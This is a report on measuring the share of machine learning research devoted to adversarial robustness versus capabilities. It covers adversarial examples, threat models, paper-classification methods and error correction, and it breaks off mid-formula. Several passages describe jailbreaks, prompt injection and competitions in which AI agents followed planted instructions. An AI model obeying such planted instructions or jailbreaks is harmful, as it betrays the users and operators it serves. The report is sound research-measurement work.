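# How much machine learning research goes to adversarial robustness, compared with capabilities

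## What is being compared, and why forecasters compare it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an algorithm fits a model to examples, such as labelled photographs or pages of text, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most research in the field tries to make models perform better on similar material. A smaller body of research deals with inputs that somebody has chosen to make the model fail. Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on such inputs, within stated limits on what the attacker may do. This report compares the amount of research on adversarial robustness with the amount on making models more capable.

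The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled the picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the pixel values very slightly, in a pattern they computed from the network's internals. The change was about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

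The altered panda is an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has deliberately altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong. An unaltered photograph also counts if an attacker found it by searching a large collection for one that the model misclassifies.

### Scoring a model under attack

A single misclassified picture shows only that a model can fail, so researchers compare models by a rate. They usually use robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used a type of network that misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary test images in a standard set of handwritten digits. When an attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable to people, the error rate rose to 89.4%, a robust accuracy of 10.6%. Adversarial training,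 in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, raised robust accuracy to 82.1% against the same attack.

An accuracy of 70% might be good enough for ordinary use, but it is less adequate for security because an attacker can try repeatedly. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking other people's defences, said in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that 70% accuracy means an attacker has to try about four times. If each try has a 30% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

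A robust accuracy figure also depends on how good the attack was. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defence presented at a leading computer security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. Its authors' own attack raised that accuracy, although an attack should lower it. Carlini reversed the direction of the search by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence being tested, and a score that has not been tested against one is best read as an upper limit. Certified defences are an exception because they come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the stated limits can alter the model's answer.

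Those limits are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. According to IEEE's overview *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a robustness claim can't be interpreted without a threat model, because a defence that holds against one kind of attack may fail against another. A common threat model for images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%, and any wrong label counts as a success. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resisting attacks within such limits as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real attacker could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Researchers still use the narrow limits because they make it possible to compare defences.

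An attacker's knowledge of a model usually depends on their access to it. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internals, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box attack more strictly, as one that assumes no knowledge of the target model, and treats attacks that query the model as one variety.

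Hiding a network's internals from attackers protects it less than one might expect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks on their adversarially trained digit classifier worked no worse when computed from an older, undefended network. Examples from the older network fooled the classifier 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for examples computed from its own internals.

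### Attackers and ordinary change

Models also fail without an attacker, for example when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner whose images don't resemble the training data. Robustness to changes like these is separate from adversarial robustness, and the early papers contain two good demonstrations of the difference.

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. They then made adversarial versions with changes about one-sixteenth as large, and the classifier got none right. The search for these changes continued until the model failed, which guaranteed the zero, so the finding is how small a change was enough. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training a network on randomly disturbed digits would make it resist an attack. It did not. The error rate under attack was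 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without such training.

The literature nonetheless uses "robustness" for both. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines robustness research to include both deliberate attacks and incidental failures, such as those caused by using a model in a setting it was not trained for. A count of papers under that definition would include work on problems such as dirty lenses. The term "adversarial machine learning" is also too broad, because it covers the wider field of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. That field includes data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and attacks that extract private information from a model without causing it to make errors.

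Capability research, the other side of the comparison, is research intended to improve what models can do on ordinary, non-hostile inputs. Examples include work on more accurate image classifiers and on language models that solve harder mathematics problems. Because the definition depends on intention, a paper with more than one aim can be hard to classify. Adversarial training, for example, also cut the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84% in Goodfellow and colleagues' first experiments with it, and the paper's abstract presents the method as a way to reduce ordinary test error. One way around this difficulty is to define the other categories and count all remaining papers as capability research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort conference papers and assigned those without a safety, ethics or reliability focus to a class called "General ML". That class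 would also include a purely theoretical result about learning, although it may not make any model more capable.

### A short history

People attacked learning systems before neural networks became popular. Rando and colleagues date attacks on spam filters to 2004, when the goal was to get a junk message past a simple classifier. In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", and they presented it the next year. At the end of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method fast enough to produce adversarial examples in bulk, which made adversarial training practical. The literature grew quickly from about 2017. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, pointed to a fuller list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. Akhtar and colleagues reported in 2021 that over 3,000 papers on attacks and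 defences had appeared since their first survey in 2018. Carlini's fuller list ended in September 2025 with 13,697 papers, according to *New pages*, a Waseda University notice announcing a continuation of the list.

After 2022, when chatbots based on large language models reached the general public, much of the field moved from images to text. Much of its work now concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and draws out harmful content. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Neither has an equivalent of the 8/255 rule. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and that whether an answer counts as harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Results are therefore harder to compare than before,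 though the threat models are more realistic.

### Why forecasters want the ratio

Capability research largely determines when systems are useful enough for companies to release. The worry is that if robustness gets less work and improves more slowly, the systems in use at a given date may be able to do far more than their predecessors while remaining easy to exploit. Attackers also gain more from exploiting a more capable system. Taking over an agent with access to a company's mail and accounts could achieve much more than tricking a chatbot into rudeness.

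In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI disputed the assumption, which it thought common among safety researchers, that robustness would arrive by itself as systems improved. Its main example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human but lost 97% of games to an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Go should have been a hard case for the attacker, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These odds are subjective and more than three years old, but they show what a forecaster is trying to estimate.

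A lopsided ratio of capabilities research to robustness research would be harmless if models became robust simply by becoming more capable. FAR.AI concedes that capability often helps. For example, pre-training on large datasets makes image classifiers harder to attack. But evidence from AI agents suggests that capability doesn't reliably improve robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public attack competition, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the much larger and more capable GPT-4.5 and found no proportional difference in robustness. It also found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two models of similar ability, differed substantially in robustness.

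In a later and broader competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, under rules that helped the attackers by showing them the full conversation. Robustness depended more on model family and training method than on raw capability. This may be the most useful finding for the present question, because it suggests that robustness depends on what developers choose to do, which is a reason to ask how much of their work goes into it.

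Capability research also gives attackers better tools. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that human testers may be close to exhausting the attacks they can find, especially against Gemini models. When they used a more capable AI agent as the attacker, it could still reliably get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The planted instructions asked for random, harmless actions, so the test measured whether a model obeys text it should ignore, not whether it recognises danger. A forecaster who assumes that attacks won't improve will therefore tend to be too optimistic about robustness. In a 2021–22 forecasting contest, progress fell short of predictions on only one benchmark, which measured robustness.

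### Papers, effort and progress

The argument about exploitable systems is about progress, while the available data are mostly about papers. Effort falls between the two, and writers on the subject often conflate all three.

Output, the number of papers, is the easiest to measure, but it can mislead over short periods. In a review of AI forecasting questions, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy noted that the number of new preprints in a subfield over about six months may depend more on the conference calendar than on underlying growth.

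Effort is the time, money and computing that go into research, whether or not anyone publishes it. The number of papers is a poor measure of effort. Carlini says that two days are enough to find out whether a new defence for image classifiers works, while a report on a large language model can represent the work of hundreds of people. Counting each as one paper could overstate the share of effort that goes to robustness. Paper counts can also understate that share, because a safeguard that a company builds into its product may never become a paper.

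Progress is what the research effort achieves, and the image literature is a discouraging precedent. In his talk, Carlini described over nine thousand papers in ten years and "very limited progress" on the small problem they addressed. The best robust accuracy on a standard set of small images rose steadily until 2020. At that rate it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame research goals that rewarded good scores over rigorous testing, so that later evaluations found flaws in most of the defences that had seemed effective. A defence and the attack that breaks it add two papers to the total but may leave robust accuracy unchanged.

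Rando and colleagues expect language models to make this worse. The version of their paper for a 2026 conference has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. That claim is too strong if progress includes making attacks harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that people and algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

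Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. FAR.AI rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness, because the field had given it significant attention, and low to medium on tractability, because the results were modest. A small share of machine learning research does not refute the neglectedness rating, because the field is so large that a small share can still contain thousands of papers.

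## Deciding which papers count as robustness and which as capability research

Any count of robustness papers depends on which neighbouring topics it includes. The narrowest count includes only papers on adversarial examples. Wider counts add poisoned training data, formal verification (mathematical proof that a model behaves as specified), distribution shift (a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) and language model safeguards.

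### How far the robustness side extends

CSET's broad definition of robustness comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which grouped papers by how often they cite one another. Three groups contained a substantial amount of robustness research. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. The second had 967 papers on a mix of adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. The third had 781 papers, mainly on testing and verification. Including the two smaller groups raises the count by 40%, but the effect of widening the definition beyond adversarial examples is somewhat smaller, because both groups also contain papers on that topic.

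Distribution shift might add far more papers, but Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their list of keywords because the phrase turns up across so many areas of machine learning. The topic seems prominent in safety research. Words like "domain", "distribution" and "adapt" stand out in the titles and abstracts covered by *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, as do "adversarial" and "attack".

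Broad definitions differ in what they include. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, includes poisoning, privacy attacks and supply-chain tampering, but leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, reported that a search of the preprint server arXiv found more than 11,354 articles in this field from 2021 to July 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at CSET defines AI safety research to include distribution shift and corrupted data, so a paper on dirty camera lenses would count. It excludes most work on privacy, which would probably rule out a paper on stopping a model from leaking personal data.

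Whether attack papers count as robustness research is also debatable, since they don't make any system harder to attack. Excluding them would change the totals a great deal. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) tallies the attack and defence papers that surveys of the field cite. A 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning cited 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, so counting only defences would leave out almost two-thirds of the papers. A 2023 survey of certified robustness, by contrast, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. It is better to include attack papers, because nobody can tell whether a defence works without a good attack to test it.

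A paper on language-model safeguards counts as robustness research if it tests them under attack, but not if it only covers training a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates a system's ordinary safety from its robustness by testing it with and without an attack, and calls the difference between the two rates of acceptable answers the "Resilience Gap". If a chatbot answers acceptably 95% of the time when people ask for harmful things plainly and 70% of the time when they use jailbreaks, its gap is 25 percentage points. A training method that raises both rates by three points makes the chatbot safer but doesn't change the gap.

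### What to compare it with

Robustness papers could be compared with all AI papers, all machine learning papers, or only papers meant to improve performance. Counting all AI papers would include many applications, such as a hospital team using an existing network to read scans. Papers from the main machine learning conferences include fewer applications, but they also cover theory, fairness and interpretability (research on how models work internally). Papers meant to improve performance are the closest match to capability research as defined here, but identifying them requires someone to judge the purpose of every paper.

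ETO's rules for identifying safety research include two reasonable signs of capability research. ETO excludes any paper that improves accuracy or efficiency in general, such as one on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. It also treats heavy emphasis on benchmark gains as a sign that a paper is not about safety.

The choice of comparison group often matters less than the definition of robustness. If half of all conference papers aim at performance, comparing robustness papers with that half instead of the whole conference doubles the ratio, but changing the definition of robustness can change it by much more. Whatever the group, the robustness papers must come from the same body of literature, because dividing the number of robustness preprints from everywhere by the number of papers at three conferences would give a meaningless ratio.

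### A count of 55,794 conference papers

A 2026 study covered every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, described as "frontier & misalignment"; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models, and "misalignment" to systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each safety paper also received one of 17 subdomains and a score for how central safety was to it.

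| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 298 were classified under adversarial robustness and 286 under red-teaming. Robustness alone makes up 0.5% of all accepted papers, and the two together make up 1.0%. Adding the 199 papers on safeguards raises the share to 1.4%. The combined figures are more dependable than the separate ones because a paper that invents a jailbreak and then tests a filter against it could reasonably go in any of the three subdomains.

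The 2019 row looks far too low. It has nine safety papers on all subjects, while Carlini's list already held over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples that year. The list spanned several years and was not limited to three conferences, so the comparison is unfair to the study, but the next few rows are hardly better. From 2019 to 2022 the conferences accepted 16,042 papers, and the study found 114 on safety. Even if all 114 had been about adversarial robustness, the subject would have made up only 0.7% of the total, during the boom in attack and defence papers that Akhtar and colleagues recorded.

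The definition of the safety class probably explains this. A paper about changing pixels to fool an image classifier concerns neither a frontier model nor misalignment, so the language model had to put it in another class. Judging by the names of the classes, most such papers probably went to truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Some may have gone to general capabilities, especially if they presented adversarial training as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. That would be a worse error here, because it would count robustness work as capability research.

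Anyone can check this, because the researchers published their prompts, their spreadsheets and the model's reasoning for each paper. It would involve taking the 2019 papers with "adversarial" in the title, discarding those on generative adversarial networks (a method of producing images that usually has nothing to do with attackers), and counting how many of the rest were put in each class. Until someone does this, the 298 papers are best read as a count of robustness work on frontier models, but they are a poor estimate of robustness research as a whole.

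The definition also distorts the trend. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot fits the safety class much better than one on fooling an image classifier. When researchers moved from images to chatbots after 2022, their papers would have moved into the safety class even if they were doing no more adversarial work than before. This probably accounts for part of the 25-fold rise in safety's share, including the jump from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Measuring how much would require reclassifying the older papers under a definition that treats both kinds of attack alike.

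A forecaster could conclude that robustness was gaining or losing ground within safety research, depending on how the papers were classified. In the 2026 study, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. By Silva's count, work on understanding models made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 but only 32.5% five years later, while a combined group of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The two sources are not fully comparable, because Silva included conferences on AI ethics, and the early numbers are small (the 2026 study found only 26 safety papers for 2020).

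The study leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, although the researchers acknowledge that much safety work appears in them. It also leaves out computer security conferences, which publish a good deal of work on attacks. The language model was given only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a robustness experiment that the abstract did not mention.

### Research that serves both sides

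Some people regard robustness as a kind of capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument that self-driving cars are not widely deployed because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust would make them more capable. It also gives a counterargument, that a person who becomes resistant to poison does not become noticeably more intelligent. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments could not settle the question, so they measured the relationship between robustness and capabilities.

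Ren and colleagues computed one capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most between models (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They called any correlation below 40% low. For image models, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the capability score.

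| Robustness test | Inputs | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Sentences that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that an algorithm computes from a model's internals | −28.4% |
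| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote and shared | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs with computed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

The tests at the top consist of fixed inputs that were hard for older models, so a developer can now score well on them by training a better model, without working on robustness. The attacks in AdvGLUE made almost no difference to the correlation, which was 61.7% for the same questions without the attacks.

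The negative figures need more caution. With 26 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two of the three jailbreak results fall short of that. The result for computed pixel changes is firmer because it comes from 63 models. All 63 had undergone adversarial training, and those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be easier to attack.

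These results are dated, since the chat models are from 2024 or earlier. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the jailbreak comparison with newer models, three published jailbreak templates and a capability score from two tests. The correlation was +8% for 21 models from 2024–25 and +34% for a larger set of 41. Ren and colleagues used different attacks and a different capability measure, so the change of sign doesn't show that capable models have become better at resisting jailbreaks. The difference between +8% and +34% could itself be due to chance.

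Wang and colleagues also illustrate how unreliable small samples are. They found a correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +2% among 18 models. In the competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, capability was also only weakly linked to robustness against prompt injection. The evidence so far supports treating work on jailbreaks and prompt injection as distinct from capability research, but not work whose only result is a better score on an old, fixed test.

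A correlation describes a benchmark, however, and counting research requires classifying papers. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where most of the *Safetywashing* team was based, states in its overview *AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. This policy is sensible for choosing projects but hard to apply to other people's abstracts, where researchers rarely explain why a method works. ETO's test is easier to use. A paper's main subject has to qualify, so a short passage on safety in a paper about something else is not enough.

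### An inclusion rule

The rule below classifies each paper by its main claim, as judged from the title and abstract. It defines robustness narrowly and keeps neighbouring topics separate, so that anyone repeating the count can add them back.

1. **Robustness:** the paper attacks, defends, tests or certifies a system against inputs that someone chose to make it fail. Jailbreaks and prompt injections count.
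2. **Capability:** the paper tries to raise or measure performance on ordinary inputs. A better score on a fixed set of hard inputs also goes here, even if the set has "adversarial" in its name.
3. **Neither:** everything else. Papers on poisoned training data, privacy attacks, verification without an attacker, accidental distribution shift, or safeguards without an attack get a note of their topic. All of them stay in the total when computing robustness's share.
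4. **Dual:** if a paper gives equal weight to robustness and ordinary performance, it counts as robustness with a mark, so that the share can be computed with and without it.

Two of the ten titles below are the founding papers on adversarial examples. The others come from Carlini's reading list, the references of Wang and colleagues, and the surveys in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*.

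| Title | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Intriguing properties of neural networks* | Robustness | The abstract describes tiny changes that make a network misclassify images |
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | Robustness, dual | The abstract also offers adversarial training as a way to cut ordinary error |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | Robustness | Defence |
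| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | Robustness | Attacks on published defences |
| *AgentDojo* | Robustness | Tests prompt injection attacks and defences |
| *Reluplex* | Neither (verification) | A general tool for proving properties of networks |
| *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* | Neither (privacy) | The attacker wants to recover training data, not to cause errors |
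| *XSTest* | Neither (safeguards) | Tests whether models refuse harmless requests |
| *Measuring massive multitask language understanding* | Capability | Measures knowledge on ordinary questions |
| *Thresholding classifiers to maximize F1 score* | Capability | Seeks a better score on ordinary inputs |

Under the rule, five of the ten papers count as robustness research. Counting by title alone would probably give four, because the title *Intriguing properties of neural networks* doesn't indicate the paper's subject. Also counting verification and privacy attacks would give seven.

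## Finding the robustness papers and estimating the errors

Nobody can apply an inclusion rule by hand to every machine learning paper, so counting robustness papers requires a faster way to find the likely ones. The main options are to search for keywords, use a list that an expert maintains, train a classifier on such a list, or look for groups of papers that cite one another. Each method selects some papers that don't belong and misses some that do.

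Precision and recall measure the method's errors. Precision is the fraction of selected papers that are about robustness, and recall is the fraction of all robustness papers that the method selects. If a collection contains 160 robustness papers and a search returns 100 papers, of which 80 are about robustness, the search has a precision of 80% (80/100) and a recall of 50% (80/160).

### A comparison of methods on AI papers

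*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared several methods on the easier problem of finding AI papers in general. It used one collection of papers from arXiv, where authors label their papers by subfield and volunteer editors check the labels, and another from 13 leading AI conferences.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
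| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study (similarity to text describing each field) | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv labels | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The classifier had an advantage, because it learned from arXiv's labels and its training data included many of the conference papers. The conference test was also a little unfair to every method, since it treated every paper at those conferences as AI research. For example, it counted a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, as one of the classifier's misses. Even so, CSET's 104 hand-picked English terms did poorly, missing half of the conference papers.

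These errors also affect the total number of AI papers, which is used to calculate the share that are about robustness. When Schoeberl and colleagues ran the four methods on 72 million publications of all kinds, each method selected between 1.7 and 2.7 million as AI papers. Together the methods selected five million different papers, but only about 595,000 appeared in all four sets. Dividing the same number of robustness papers by the smallest total instead of the largest would raise the share by 57%.

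### Keywords

Searching titles for "adversarial" brings in a lot of work on generative adversarial networks. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), for example, reviews the use of these networks to detect and mitigate threats, though its title sounds like a survey of robustness research. The search also misses relevant papers. Waseda University's continuation of Carlini's list gave ten papers from August 2026 a score of 99% or 100%, and four of them, including *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, don't have "adversarial" in the title. Searching abstracts as well would probably find most of these, but it would also bring in more false positives.

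Keyword lists also go out of date. Toner and Acharya used ten phrases for robustness, including "adversarial example", "machine learning security" and "graceful degradation". None would match a paper that described its subject only as jailbreaks or prompt injection. A forecaster who kept using such a list could wrongly conclude that robustness research was declining when researchers had only changed what they attack.

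Reading a random sample of the results will reveal false positives. Misses are harder to notice, but one check is to see how many papers already known to be relevant, such as those cited in a survey, the search finds. An odd mix of results can also be a sign of misses. Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, analysed papers from the Scopus database and reported that more than 90% of recent publications were in journals. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so the study probably missed a good deal of it.

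### Carlini's list

To qualify for Carlini's list, which stopped at 13,697 papers in September 2025, a paper had to be mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. Carlini called the list "unfiltered", meaning that quality was not a criterion.

The main advantage of such a list is that an expert can recognise a relevant paper whatever words it uses, but the boundary depends on one person's judgement. Lorenz keeps a parallel list, *Adversarial Examples (Related Work)*, modelled on Carlini's and using the same rule, and warns that some judgement calls may be inconsistent and some papers may be missing. Unlike the inclusion rule above, this rule admits papers that use adversarial examples to study something else, and it doesn't clearly cover prompt injection.

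There are also too many new papers for one person to read carefully. In 2019, Carlini said the field was growing by more than one paper a day, and between then and September 2025 the list grew by about six a day. Software therefore adds new papers to Lorenz's list, each with a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be relevant, and about twice a week Lorenz removes the irrelevant ones. This improves precision but does little for recall, because Lorenz reviews the papers the software added, not the much larger number it rejected.

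### The Waseda classifier

Waseda University trained a classifier on Carlini's list and used it to add later papers. The classifier represents each paper by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that paper and rare in others (TF-IDF). Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines the weights into a score between 0% and 100%. The page lists every arXiv paper that scores at least 40%, which includes 2,806 papers from between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026.

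Waseda reports an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.998 on papers held out from training. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random paper from Carlini's list a higher score than a random paper not on it. The classifier therefore ranks about two in a thousand such pairs the wrong way round, compared with half for random guessing.

Even with a nearly perfect AUC, precision can be poor if the topic is rare. Suppose that 100 papers out of 100,000 belong on the list, and that 0.2% of the other papers, about 200, score higher than all of them. The AUC is 0.998, but a threshold low enough to include all 100 relevant papers would also include the 200 others, for a precision of 33%. If 1,000 papers belonged, the same AUC would allow a precision of 83%. The AUC also depends on what the other papers are about, because a paper on attacking an image classifier is much easier to distinguish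 from one on astronomy than from one on data poisoning.

The scores give a rough idea of the precision. In August 2026 the list gained 226 papers, with an average score of 67%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, Carlini would have included about 152 of them. Some papers that scored below 40% would also have qualified, so cutting the total by a third would be an overcorrection. Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% would remove 55 of the 226 papers, almost a quarter.

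The papers near the threshold show how far the list drifts from adversarial examples. Fourteen of the August papers scored 40% or 41%. Judging by their titles, they fall into these groups:

| Group | Papers | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Robustness under the inclusion rule | 4 | *LongPIBench*, a test of prompt injection |
| Backdoors and privacy attacks | 2 | *DeepInvert*, on recovering text from a model's internal representations |
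| Unclear from the title | 3 | *MarkNull*, on removing watermarks from AI-generated images |
| Something else | 5 | *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* |

The last example is about game theory. Another paper in that group, *AdvFD*, uses an "adversarial" method to generate better images, which makes it capability research. Four to seven of the fourteen papers are about robustness, depending on how the unclear cases are counted, so a score of about 40% seems roughly right, although the sample is tiny.

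Some papers with higher scores don't belong either. A paper on detecting SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, scored 73%, presumably because it shares much of its vocabulary with robustness papers. A July paper on membership privacy, which concerns whether an attacker can tell that a person's data was used in training, scored 90%.

By contrast, the classifier probably misses some papers on prompt injection, scoring them just below the 40% cutoff for the page. Eleven August titles mention prompt injection, and their median score was 51%, compared with 65% for the whole month. The classifier learned its vocabulary from a list dominated by older work, so its recall may get worse as researchers move from images to agents. The held-out AUC would not detect this decline, because the held-out papers came from the same period as the training data.

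### Citation clusters

Citation clusters, or groups of papers that often cite one another, can include papers with unusual vocabulary, as long as their authors cite the usual literature. Toner and Acharya used them to look for research on robustness and two other areas of AI safety, in four steps:

1. They took keywords from three overviews of AI safety and the papers those overviews cited, leaving out terms that were too broad.
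2. They selected clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, including the most cited papers and those with the most citation links to the rest of the cluster. They removed clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction, which left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and estimated what fraction was relevant. They dropped clusters below 40%, which left eight, three of them on robustness.

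The low threshold in the second step makes the method less sensitive to the choice of keywords, because a cluster could qualify even if 95% of its papers used none of them. The last step also estimates precision, which many counts don't do. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevant fraction gives an adjusted total.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant | Adjusted count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
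| Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Testing and verification | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| **Total** | **6,154** | | **5,640** |

Toner and Acharya give a margin of ten percentage points either way for each relevance estimate. If all three were off by that much in the same direction, the total would be about 5,000 or 6,000. The estimates use CSET's broad definition of robustness, so 5,640 is too high as a count of papers on adversarial examples alone.

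The adjustment removes false positives but does not add the papers the method missed. Toner and Acharya think plenty of relevant papers are in clusters they did not select. For instance, a paper on attacking a speech recognition system might cite mostly speech research and end up in a speech cluster. The total is therefore probably a low estimate of the robustness research in their data.

The count is also difficult to repeat. Clusters change as new papers cite old ones, and a major update in August 2021 dissolved the original clusters before the study came out. Toner and Acharya list the closest match for each, but any difference between the old and new sizes would reflect the regrouping as well as any growth. The study's main text and appendix also give different relevance rates for two of the reward learning clusters (81% and 56% for one of them), though their robustness figures match.

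### Correcting a measured share

When a topic is rare, even a low false-positive rate can badly inflate its estimated share. The false-positive rate is the fraction of off-topic papers that the method selects. Suppose, for example, that a collection of 100,000 papers contains 1,500 on robustness, a true share of 1.5%, and that a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- It finds 95% of the 1,500 robustness papers, which is 1,425.
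- It wrongly selects 1% of the other 98,500 papers, which is 985.
- It selects 2,410 papers in all, for a measured share of 2.4%.
- Its precision is 1,425 / 2,410, or 59%.

The measured share is 60% too high, although the classifier makes the right decision on almost 99% of papers.

If both error rates are known, the calculation can be run backwards. The measured share is the sum of the correct and incorrect selections:

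measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

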